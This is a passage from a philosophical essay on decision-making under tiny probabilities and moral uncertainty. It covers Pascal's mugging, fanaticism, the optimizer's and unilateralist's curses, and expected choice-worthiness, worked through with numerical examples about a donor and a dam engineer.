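The obvious fix is to ignore small probabilities of *making a difference*. The donor works out what each option adds to or takes away from what would have happened anyway, and applies tail discounting to that difference. The research has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of making any difference, whatever the background, so she gives to the charity.

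But the repair leads to the other half of Cibinel's dilemma. Suppose someone ignores any chance of 5% or less of making a difference, and has a certain $1,000,000. She will pay a small fee to swap it for a 95% chance of $1,000,000 plus a certain $50, because she ignores the 5% chance of losing the million. For the same reason, she will pay again to swap that for a 90% chance of $1,000,000 plus a certain $100. If she is then offered her original million back, she will pay a third fee to get it, because a 10-percentage-point increase in her chance of having the million is too large to ignore. She ends up with what she started with, minus three fees. A 5% cut-off is absurdly high, but a lower one would lead to the same result after more swaps.

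The rule can also recommend an option that is less likely than its rival to reach some levels of total value and no more likely to reach any other level. Barrett admits both drawbacks and still leans towards this rule. It fits his strong intuitions that the donor shouldn't fund research that will almost certainly make no difference, and that things she can't affect shouldn't change how she ranks her options.

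### The case for accepting fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts the recommendation that almost everyone else tries to avoid. Wilkinson first questions how far we should trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people ignore a 1% chance, their confidence that they may ignore a chance of 10⁻¹⁸ is weak evidence that they may. It is still some evidence, though. People who learn that they have wrongly ignored a 1% chance usually want to correct the mistake, whereas Barrett reports that his resistance to fanaticism grows as he thinks about it.

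Wilkinson also argues that a ranking shouldn't depend on scale. If a 90% chance of saving 2 lives is better than saving 1 for certain, then a 90% chance of saving 2 billion should be better than saving 1 billion for certain. The bounded curve above breaks this rule, because with k at 100 million it favours the gamble when the numbers are small and the sure thing when they are in the billions. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept rankings that depend on scale or be extremely sensitive to tiny changes in probability. The second option means judging, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, that a trivial benefit at the higher probability is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

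His most striking argument is about ancient Egypt. A donor choosing between two charities today shouldn't need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because neither donation affects them. But suppose she cares about the total value of everything that ever happens and is very unsure how much value ancient Egypt contained. An extra 1,000 lives lift the total past a given mark only if everything else falls short of that mark by less than 1,000 lives. If her uncertainty covers an enormous range, this is very unlikely for any particular mark. If the research succeeds, however, it lifts the total past the mark from almost any starting point.

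With enough uncertainty of the right shape, the research has at least as good a chance as the charity of exceeding any given level of value, and a better chance of exceeding some levels. It then *stochastically dominates* the charity. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that this makes an option better. In Barrett's case, a spread on the order of 10²¹ lives would be enough. So the donor should fund the research if she includes her uncertainty about Egypt, but may give to the charity if she leaves it out.

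Wilkinson then describes a worse case. Suppose the donor could spend years studying an ancient civilisation until she knew exactly how much value it contained. She can predict that, whatever she finds, she will then consider the charity at least as good as the research. But until she has studied the civilisation, she must consider the research better.

Barrett replies that fanatics can't stop Egypt from affecting their decisions either. The argument relies on the principle that adding the same background to two options should never change their ranking. Following the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, he points out that this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance whether or not one rejects fanaticism. The conflict comes from the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the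 third, and so on.

Wilkinson gives a version of the proof in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Option H gives this game if a separate coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. Option T does the reverse. The two offer the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good. Now add H to each of them as background:

- H plus H has a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 4 lives, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on.
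- T plus H has a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on.

The second is plainly better, so adding the same background has changed the ranking.

Wilkinson responds by weakening the principle so that it covers only backgrounds that are statistically independent of the options. In the proof, the background is one of the options, so the weaker principle doesn't apply. The argument about Egypt still works, because nothing the donor does today is correlated with life in ancient Egypt. Barrett objects that the donor can't be sure of this. Some fact about physics or human nature might affect both ancient lives and the results of her donation, and then the weaker principle would not apply to her choice.

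Wilkinson recognises a further reason for doubt. Together with stochastic dominance, his weaker independence principle implies almost every recommendation of expected value theory, including its indifference to risk. Anyone who thinks moderate caution is reasonable will want to reject one of the two principles, and the independence principle is the less secure. His argument still shows that rejecting fanaticism has a drawback even for someone who never meets a mugger. She must either let remote history affect her choices or, like Barrett, judge options by the difference they make and give up stochastic dominance.

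### A ticket worth more than any prize

The St Petersburg game also causes trouble for fanaticism directly. The chance of winning 2ⁿ lives is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible result contributes exactly 1 life to the expected value:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, although every prize is finite, so a person who maximises expected value should prefer the ticket to any prize it could give. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some weak further assumptions, any reckless theory has a similar problem, not just expected value theory.

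Barrett explains how to exploit such a person. Suppose she holds a St Petersburg ticket with prizes in dollars, and values every dollar equally. Someone offers her a second ticket, decided by a different coin, that pays $1 more for every possible number of tosses. It is better, so she pays a small fee to swap. The second coin then first lands heads on its third toss, and she wins $9. Her old ticket is still undecided and worth more to her than any finite sum, so she will pay any finite price to get it back. The same thing happens whatever the second ticket pays, so she could have predicted from the start that she would pay twice and end up with the ticket she started with.

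Ignoring small probabilities avoids this trap. With a cut-off of one in a million, only the first 20 tosses count and the ticket is worth about $20. Bounded utility avoids it too. A fanatic could commit in advance to keeping the second ticket, or she could say nobody should expect to handle infinitely many possible prizes sensibly. But committing in advance would also stop someone who ignores small probabilities from trading in circles. If these traps are evidence of irrationality, they count at least as heavily against fanaticism as against its rivals.

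### Tarsney's intermediate view

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) considers full fanaticism irrational because of the St Petersburg trades. He also rejects the most general form of the opposite view, that a large enough certain improvement always beats a small enough change in the probability of anything else.

A draw among 100 equally likely tickets, each worth 1,000 happy lives, illustrates Tarsney's argument. Suppose someone would always accept a 1% chance of losing any number of lives in return for one extra life for certain. By her standards, adding 1 life to every ticket and taking 100 from the first is an improvement. She then adds 1 life to every ticket and takes 100 from the second, and so on. After 100 such improvements, every ticket has gained 100 lives and lost 100, so she is back where she started. If she ignored only chances below one in a million, she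 would need about a million steps. Tarsney accepts that such a long circle is less troubling in practice, but he still thinks it rules the view out.

He argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes between these two extremes. A person may use any bounded utility function that always gives better outcomes more utility. The limit on utility can be so high that she behaves like a fanatic in every choice she will ever face, or low enough that she usually prefers a sure thing. She may also leave some comparisons between long shots and safe bets unsettled, as long as her choices aren't certain to leave her worse off than she could have been.

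He supports this range with a case in which people care about the overall result, not just what each option adds. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two spaceships. Which ship would work depends on which of two equally likely theories is true. The first ship will work only if the true theory is the one on which the universe contains millions of other civilisations. The second will work only if it is the one on which we are almost certainly alone. Each ship would save the same number of people if it worked. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer the second, because it makes a lifeless universe much less likely. If so, distant civilisations that nobody can affect may matter to the choice. This makes the intuition behind the Egypt argument less secure, but it doesn't refute Wilkinson's weaker principle, since the presence of other civilisations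 is correlated with which ship works.

A view that permits so much may seem to offer little guidance. Tarsney's answer turns the Egypt argument into a practical result. People really are very uncertain about how much value the rest of the world contains. Nobody knows how many animals have ever lived, or whether their lives were good or bad on balance. He estimates that this uncertainty alone covers a range of at least billions of human lives. If extreme totals aren't too improbable, a long shot with an astronomical prize stochastically dominates a sure gain when

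probability of success > sure gain ÷ spread of the background

where the spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the possible totals. If the spread is a billion lives, saving 1,000 people for certain loses to any such long shot with a probability above about one in a million. Every rule that respects stochastic dominance must then agree with expected value, including bounded utility in its usual form and tail discounting. The donor doesn't have to be a fanatic to choose the long shot.

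Barrett's research is still far below the threshold, because a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would require a spread of about 10²¹ lives. Tarsney thinks some real choices are above it. A donor can save one life through public health programmes for about $3,500, and he thinks spending the same money on preventing human extinction would probably stochastically dominate this, though he admits the estimates leave room for disagreement. He doesn't think the argument requires someone to wear full protective equipment every day in case she is carrying an unknown disease that could end humanity. Maximising expected value might require it, but the chance is too small for stochastic dominance to settle the matter.

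The result depends on adding up value impartially across all times and places. It doesn't apply to someone who gives extra weight to her own town, or who accepts Barrett's preferred rule and judges only the difference she makes.

### What to tell the mugger

Pascal can refuse the mugger without lowering his credence in the promise from 10⁻¹⁶ to zero. He might refuse because his utility has a limit, which is a fact about what he values, or because his decision rule ignores small probabilities. Neither reason is a further belief about the mugger, which is a problem for the claim that every good reason not to act must be a belief. Separately, Pascal may think that 10⁻¹⁶ is too high, or doubt that he can estimate such numbers at all.

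A fanatic with these credences should regard the mugger's offer as better than keeping a wallet worth one happy day. But whether she should pay depends on what else she could do with the money. Wilkinson describes speculative research that has a minute probability of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic who takes that possibility seriously will give her wallet to the researchers instead, and if she thinks this is absurd, her objection is to fanaticism and not only to paying muggers.

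If utility is bounded, the answer depends on the limit. If no future could be worth more to Pascal than a billion happy days, the promise is worth at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁹ days, which is less than a hundredth of a second, so he should keep his wallet. If his limit is far above 10¹⁶ days, he may still have to pay.

If Pascal uses tail discounting, he should usually refuse the mugger. But if he already has, say, a 1% credence in an afterlife at least as long as the one on offer, the extra 10⁻¹⁶ probability from the mugger's offer counts in full, and he should pay. If he instead judges only the difference that paying would make, he can refuse regardless of what he believes about heaven. He should then watch out for a long series of small offers, which someone could use to lead him back to where he started.

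On Tarsney's view, Pascal may refuse, or pay if he is willing to take such long shots. But he can't rationally commit himself to accepting every favourable long shot without limit. Background uncertainty doesn't require him to pay. Even if the wallet held enough money to save a life, a spread of a billion lives in that uncertainty would put the threshold for having to pay at about one in a billion, and his credence in the mugger is ten million times smaller than that.

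## Correcting for errors in one's own reasoning

The reasoning behind Pascal's figure of 10⁻¹⁶ could be wrong, and so could the reasoning behind the engineer's 0.5. Most of the defences in Roy's post allow for such errors. Each of these can be written as a calculation, and not all of them favour caution.

### Doubting the argument

If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, what credence should a reader have in the catastrophe? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer that the report only gives the chance of a catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The reader needs two more numbers. With X for the claim and A for the argument being sound,

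P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument, if sound, makes a claim 99% likely. A reader is 70% sure the argument is sound, and would have a credence of 0.05 in the claim if the argument is unsound. Her credence in the claim should be 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 0.71. The 0.05 is easy to forget. It is roughly the credence she would have if she had never heard the argument, because a bad argument for a claim usually isn't evidence against it.

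When the stakes are lopsided, a correction of this size often doesn't change the decision. On the engineer's original numbers, opening the gates is better whenever her credence in a collapse is above 0.004. Even if the dam were certain to hold whenever her model was wrong, she should stay at home only if she thought the model had less than a 0.8% chance of being right.

Tiny probabilities are much more sensitive to the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They think a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. One analysis of biomedical journals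 estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in that analysis had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the estimate itself. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the safety case relied on the Earth's survival so far,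 which people would observe whether or not such disasters were common. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small contributes almost nothing to the sum, so nearly all of a reader's credence in disaster should come from the chance that the physicists are mistaken.

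Humility about one's own reasoning can make drastic conclusions harder to dismiss. Barrett's donor thinks that research into a mythical substance has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument for this figure is wrong, and the research has a one in a million chance of success in that case, her credence should be about 10⁻⁹. The expected value of the research then rises from a billion lives to a billion billion. If she ignores probabilities below one in 2 quadrillion, which was Monton's cut-off, she could dismiss the research before she allowed for this possible error, but not afterwards.

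Doubt about the colliders works the same way. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the safety case is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the expected death toll from running the collider is 650, given the 6.5 billion people then alive. Ord and colleagues asked for more analysis by people who had not produced the first safety case, a milder step than the sabotage someone might think this figure justifies. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

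One objection is that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks balance. Pascal can't use this reply as easily, because the mugger has offered a reward for only one of his two options. But he can question the one-in-a-million figure. A mistake in his estimate wouldn't by itself make a magical repayment likely. If he thinks he would still put the probability at around 10⁻¹⁶ after finding the mistake, then the possibility of a mistake gives him no reason to change his estimate.

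So the correction depends heavily on P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues call the hardest term to estimate. As with the deer, refusing to estimate it doesn't avoid the problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about public risks in general. Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in 10 million.

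### The option that looks best

A different error comes from comparing several options and choosing the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three options that are all worth zero, with unbiased estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed. With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the disappointment averages about 2. Someone who reads thirty radical proposals and devotes her life to the most impressive one should expect disappointment for the same reason.

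The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what she would have expected of such an option before studying it. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves,

corrected value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and error variances, and a variance is a standard deviation squared. Suppose options of this kind average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and she estimates one of them at 10 with an error of 3. Then w is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1, and the corrected value is 1.

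This often doesn't change what she should do. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, emphasises that the estimate is too high but the choice itself may be fine. If all her estimates are equally reliable and she has the same prior for every option, the estimates shrink in proportion and the same option still ranks first. When reliability varies, the order can change. A modest option with an estimate of 2 and an error of 0.5 keeps 80% of its value, or 1.6, and beats the option that looked five times as good.

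The act can still look better than doing nothing, since 1 is more than 0. She needs a lower prior mean to reverse that. If acts this drastic average −2, the same estimate of 10 shrinks to −2 + 0.1 × 12, or −0.8, and she should not act.

A high estimate can have a lower corrected value than a moderate one. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites Denrell and Liu (2012), who found that the top performer is not always the best choice when extreme performance is a sign of unreliability. Suppose someone thinks her method is equally likely to have an error of 0.5 or 3. With a prior mean of 0, an estimate of 2 has a corrected value of about 0.8, but an estimate of 5 has a corrected value of only 0.5, because a method with an error of 0.5 would almost never produce an estimate that high.

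The correction depends on the prior, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that it fails if the prior is wrong. If such options actually vary with a standard deviation of 10, the estimate of 10 should shrink only to 9.2. People with radical beliefs tend to think that some options are vastly better than others, so by their own prior they should shrink their estimates very little. The same problem affects *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026), which applies a model of the curse to threats to human survival. The model assumes from the start that there are almost no high-probability threats, so a critic who thinks there are some will not accept its result.

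### When any one of several people could act

Now suppose that ten people, rather than one, could each carry out the same harmful act, and that each has a 0.1 chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) names this problem after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but whether the act happens depends on the most optimistic person, who is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, reportedly because "a few rabbits could do little harm". Many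 other people could have imported rabbits but hadn't.

One of the three remedies they describe is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning, but this takes time, and sometimes the dispute is about whether to release the information.

Another is for each person to ask what the act is worth *given* that she is the most enthusiastic person in the group. In one version of their model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever her estimate is above 0. The threshold for each person rises to 0.54 if two people could act, and to 1 if four could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that someone who reasons like this has already dealt with the problem, so the curse doesn't strike everybody who acts alone.

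The engineer at the dam could do a version of this. Suppose that one dam in ten fails on a night like this, and that an engineer who reads the instruments is right 90% of the time. Her own conclusion that the dam will fail raises her probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.5. If a colleague then reads the instruments independently and concludes that the dam will hold, she should return to 0.1. A second such colleague lowers the probability to about 0.012, and a third to 0.0014. Opening the gates is the better choice when the probability is above 0.004, so it takes three colleagues to change her decision. If the colleagues are at home asleep and haven't read the instruments, their failure to open the gates is no evidence that the dam will hold. If all four engineers rely on the same faulty gauge, the second and third colleagues add very little evidence.

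The last remedy is to keep one's own beliefs but defer to the group when acting, or in the words of Bostrom and colleagues, "comply in action, defy in thought". A group can do this by following existing laws and customs, or by voting. If no vote is possible, each person can imagine one and abide by the likely result. Even an arbitrary norm that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias towards acting. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could decide together whether it was safe, and the pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

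The loss from deferring depends on how easy it is to recognise a good act. The table gives the chance that the act happens under three arrangements, for ten people who judge independently.

| Who decides | Harmful act, which each person favours with probability 0.1 | Good act, which each favours with probability 0.9 | Good act, which each favours with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 65% | Almost 100% | 97% |
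| The tallest person | 10% | 90% | 30% |
| A majority of at least six | 0.01% | 99.8% | 5% |

Voting does extremely well in the first two columns and badly in the last, where it blocks an act that ought to happen. Daniel Ellsberg may have been in that last situation when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would do no good, so deferring to an imagined vote among them would have stopped him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more generally to how people use the argument, often to keep someone else from doing something that might cause harm.

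Bostrom and colleagues reply that lone acts that turned out well may be more memorable than the failures. They add that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to see the papers. They also suggest that if people in the past were far too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have done some good by offsetting that deference. They suspect that scientists now get so much credit for originality that this justification is weaker.

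The second reply leaves a determined person largely free to act, because she can usually find an electorate that agrees with her. The third makes the advice depend on who receives it. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people's instinct to conform may already cancel out the curse. If so, deliberately following a principle of conformity as well would overcorrect. Roy was writing for people who had lost that instinct, so the principle is more useful to them than to most people.

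Deference can also mean going ahead with an act. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If each independently has a 0.1 chance of wrongly opposing a good one, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41%. So when one person can stop an act that everyone else supports, the argument for deference gives her a reason to go along.

### Waiting to find out

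Roy also pointed to the value of keeping one's options open. Suppose an irreversible act has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10, while not acting is worth 0. A person who gives up 1 to wait can learn the act's value and then act only if it is +10.

Act now: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

Waiting to investigate is better than acting now, even though acting now has positive expected utility. A calculation that compared acting now only with doing nothing would recommend acting. Investigating is worthwhile if it gives the right answer more than 70% of the time.

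Waiting is better here because a bad result can't be undone. If she could undo it and end up at −2 instead of −10, acting at once would be worth 5.2, slightly more than waiting. Waiting also helps only if something she might learn would change her mind. If she will go ahead whatever she finds, waiting leaves her 1 worse off.

The more confident someone is, the less reason she has to wait. In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile once her credence that the act is good reaches 0.9, so at 0.99 she would act at once. But if she got the 0.99 from an argument like the one above and corrected it to 0.71, acting now would be worth 4.2 and waiting would be worth 6.1. Without the correction, she might never have thought to investigate.

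Delay can be irreversible too. Once the engineer's dam breaks, she has no options left, and a patient who puts off an operation until the tumour has spread cannot undo the delay. People often overlook this because doing nothing feels like an option they can always take back. In the example above, waiting is better only if the chance of losing the opportunity before the answer arrives is below a half.

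### Conformity as protection

The instinct to conform, which Roy thought protected most people, needs no calculation. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of it in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found the case obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He escaped this cycle by reading other crackpots, who were nearly as persuasive and contradicted one another. At least some of them had to be wrong, so he concluded that feeling convinced was worthless as evidence about ancient history. He decided to believe the professors and stop listening to arguments on the subject.

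Alexander calls this "the correct Bayesian action", and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose he has a credence of 0.01 in some theory about the Bronze Age. If he would meet a convincing argument for it with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true, meeting one should leave his credence at 0.01. If false theories come with convincing arguments only a third as often as true ones, his credence should rise to about 0.03, which is still no reason to reorganise his life.

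He thinks that most people are right to treat far more subjects like this, because otherwise any skilled arguer could talk them into anything. He suggests that clever engineers may be over-represented among terrorists partly because nobody has ever out-argued them, and so they never had reason to learn this defence. This is speculation, and he more or less presents it that way. He also offers a rival explanation about how engineers learn to think.

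Alexander is nonetheless glad that a few people lack this defence, because only they can discover that something basic is mistaken and persuade others to consider it. *Taking Ideas Seriously (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* gives the example of the abolition of slavery, which needed people who let an argument override what everyone around them did. Someone who follows custom will behave about as well as her society does, which is not very well if that society owns slaves. The post also gives an example of the danger in acting on arguments, the Zizians, an extremist splinter group linked to eight deaths. According to the post, their decision theory required them always to escalate when threatened, even by the law, and they ended up in a shootout with police.

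The instinct to conform may also pull a person towards the drastic act if she joins a small group of intense believers. Custom can be wrong, just as argument can. *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* favours trusting intuition over following a formal theory to an extreme conclusion, because the theory might have unnoticed faults. A reader asked, "compared to what?" Intuitions are faulty too, and if the two conflict, a person still has to act on one of them. The writer had no general answer. Alexander's answer is at least usable, because he distrusts argument only in fields that are notorious for deceptive arguments and where he knows little.

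### Whether Bayes' rule is enough

The commenter in the 2020 exchange thought that false beliefs were the real danger and that Bayes' rule was the defence. Bayes' rule gives the right answer in Alexander's case, but only because he included the probability that a *false* theory would convince him. Someone who leaves that out will treat every convincing argument as strong evidence, and can end up believing Velikovsky even while following the rule exactly.

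*Bayesian Belief Protection* argues that keeping a core belief in a conspiracy can be rational by Bayesian standards when other beliefs shield it from the evidence. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in a plot, and an official inquiry finds nothing, as it would 95% of the time if there were no plot. If an honest inquiry would miss a real plot only 10% of the time, her credence should fall to about 0.1. But if she thinks that real plotters would almost certainly control the inquiry, so that it would find nothing 90% of the time, her credence should fall only to 0.49. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, so any mistake lies in what she already believed about inquiries.

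Learning about human error doesn't reliably help. *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* grants that more information could never be expected to harm a perfect Bayesian, but argues that it can harm everyone else. People work harder to attack arguments they dislike than arguments they like, and those who know the most about politics are more prone to this because their knowledge gives them more objections to raise. A believer who has just read about the optimizer's curse can use it against the options her critics favour without applying it to her own.

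Karnofsky recommends writing down predictions with probabilities and checking them later, which gives better evidence about one's own reliability. He reports that most people begin badly overconfident but improve fairly quickly with training. If 60% of the claims someone rated at 90% have come true, her next 90% estimate should probably be closer to 60%. He also suggests that when another person has heard all her evidence and still finds a claim less likely than she does, she should lower her credence at least somewhat.

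But a person's track record on elections or the weather is little evidence of how reliable she is on questions like whether sleep is death, and most beliefs that seem to demand drastic action concern questions of that kind. These beliefs tend to be unusual, and often nobody can check them until it is too late. The person holding one has to guess how reliable she is on such questions, using the same mind that produced the belief. This is one reason to settle on rules in advance.

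The commenter could correctly answer that "false arguments convince me nine times in ten" is a belief, which Bayes' rule handles like any other. But this only helps someone who has thought to ask how often false arguments convince her.

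## Modelling norms and caution as further beliefs

Besides beliefs about one's own reliability, the commenter's view has to cover everything else that can properly hold a person back, including laws, customs and the sense that some acts are simply wrong. A norm can become a belief either as a prediction about what will happen if someone breaks it or as a credence that breaking it is wrong.

### Norms as predictions

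Suppose the engineer works at a smaller dam, where opening the gates would save 10 lives on average and cost 4. If she counts only the people the water would reach, she should break in. But breaking in has other effects, which she can easily overlook because they come later and fall on people she will never meet:

- Lost trust: the operators may stop listening to engineers. A 0.3 chance that they ignore a later warning that would have saved 10 lives costs 3 expected lives.
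- Imitation: twenty engineers at other dams hear the story. If each has a 0.05 chance of wrongly copying her and killing 4 people, that costs another 4.
- Punishment: she loses her job, and for some months nobody at the dam can read the instruments properly. Say this costs 0.5.

The total is now

10 − 4 − 3 − 4 − 0.5 = −1.5

and she should stay at home. (Any imitators who turn out to be right would count on the other side.)

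This version of the commenter's view explains why a norm can matter even when one breach of it looks harmless. It also gives the engineer something to check, such as whether operators really did ignore warnings after the last break-in, and lets her work out when to make an exception. At the original dam, where 500 expected deaths were at stake, another 7.5 would not change the decision.

The problem arises when she can act in secret. If she could open the gates remotely and make it look like an electrical fault, nobody would lose trust in engineers, copy her or punish her. The total would go back to 6, so she should open them. She should also do so whenever the chance of exposure is below 0.8, since 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. Her norm against breaking in becomes closer to a norm against getting caught. Smart's ruler is the extreme case, because nobody would survive the explosion to lose trust in him.

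A secret break-in would still have some bad effects. For example, she might find the next break-in easier and do it for worse reasons. But many people think a secret break-in is at least as bad as an open one, and their reason isn't a prediction about her character. For them, the norm has to enter the calculation in some other way.

### Norms as credence that the act is wrong

The other way is to say that the engineer gives some credence to a moral view on which breaking in is wrong whatever the consequences. The best-known proposal for handling this kind of moral uncertainty treats it the way uncertainty about facts is usually treated. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, use "choice-worthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option according to a moral theory. Under their rule, a person multiplies the choice-worthiness each theory assigns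 to an option by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose someone can save 100 lives by an act that some people would call wrong. She has a credence of 0.8 in a view on which only the lives saved matter and the act scores +100, and 0.2 in a view on which the act is wrong and scores −600. Doing nothing scores 0 on both.

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−600) = 80 − 120 = −40

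She should refrain, although she thinks it 80% likely that acting is right. This is the best case for the commenter, because her credence in a norm she mostly doubts is enough to restrain her, and it enters the same sum as all her other credences.

The method can also recommend a compromise. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, a doctor called Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Susan thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. The numbers are welfare levels:

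| Option | Woman | Chimpanzee | Total if only the woman counts | Total if both count | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the woman | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is not the best option on either view, so Susan is certain that it is slightly wrong. It still looks like the sensible choice, because each alternative risks a much worse mistake. A person who follows only one moral theory will never choose an option like this.

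MacAskill and Ord argue that moral doubts should go into the same sum as doubts about facts. Their example is a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that she shouldn't eat a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether this is because she doesn't know what chickens experience, which is a question of fact, or because she doesn't know which experiences make something a person, which is a moral question. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding, which MacAskill and Ord find bizarre. They also point out that assigning probabilities to moral claims is no odder than assigning them to mathematical ones. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to $1 for a bet that wins $10 if it is a 7.

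One alternative is to act on whichever theory one finds most likely, but the decision then depends on how finely one divides up one's opinions. In the example above, the woman would act, because 0.8 is more than 0.2. But if she learns that her favourite view comes in five slightly different versions and gives each of them 0.16, the view that condemns the act becomes the single most likely theory, even though all five versions recommend acting. Choosing the option that is most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, but it ignores how wrong an act might be. MacAskill and Ord show that it can also lead her through a series of swaps to something every theory ranks below what she had at first.

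Some philosophers reject the whole approach and hold that a person ought to do whatever the true moral theory says, regardless of her credence in other theories. If breaking in is wrong, then it is wrong for the engineer however confident she is that it isn't. This view rivals the commenter's, since the norm would count against the act because it is true, not because she believes it. But the engineer can't use this advice if she doesn't know which theory is true, just as a doctor who doesn't know which drug will work can't use the advice to prescribe the one that will.

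### How the norm gives way

The same method gives a different answer when more lives are at stake. If the act would save 10,000 people and the second view still scores it at −600, then

0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × (−600) = 8,000 − 120 = +7,880

and she should act. The recommendation changes at 150 lives. Nothing about the norm has changed, and neither has her credence in it.

It would be natural to blame the fixed −600, and to replace it with a view that says explicitly how much it takes to justify the act. MacAskill and Ord describe a theory on which it is wrong to kill one person unless this saves at least 10,000. They suggest treating the killing, on that theory, as being as bad as the loss of 10,000 lives. Suppose she has a credence of 0.2 in this theory and 0.8 in one that just counts lives. If killing one person would save L others, the total is

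0.8 × (L − 1) + 0.2 × (L − 10,000) = L − 2,000.8

so she should kill to save 2,001. The norm gives way at about a fifth of the number that the norm itself demands.

A defender can reply that a norm she is only 20% sure of shouldn't bind her as firmly as it binds someone who is certain of it. That is a good answer if she knows the stakes, but a weaker one if she has talked herself into a striking belief, because her estimate of the stakes then comes from the same reasoning as the belief. An error that multiplies the number of lives by a hundred will also outweigh her moral doubts. Most people would want a norm against killing to protect them from this sort of error, but a credence in the norm does so only if the error is small enough.

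### Where the −600 comes from

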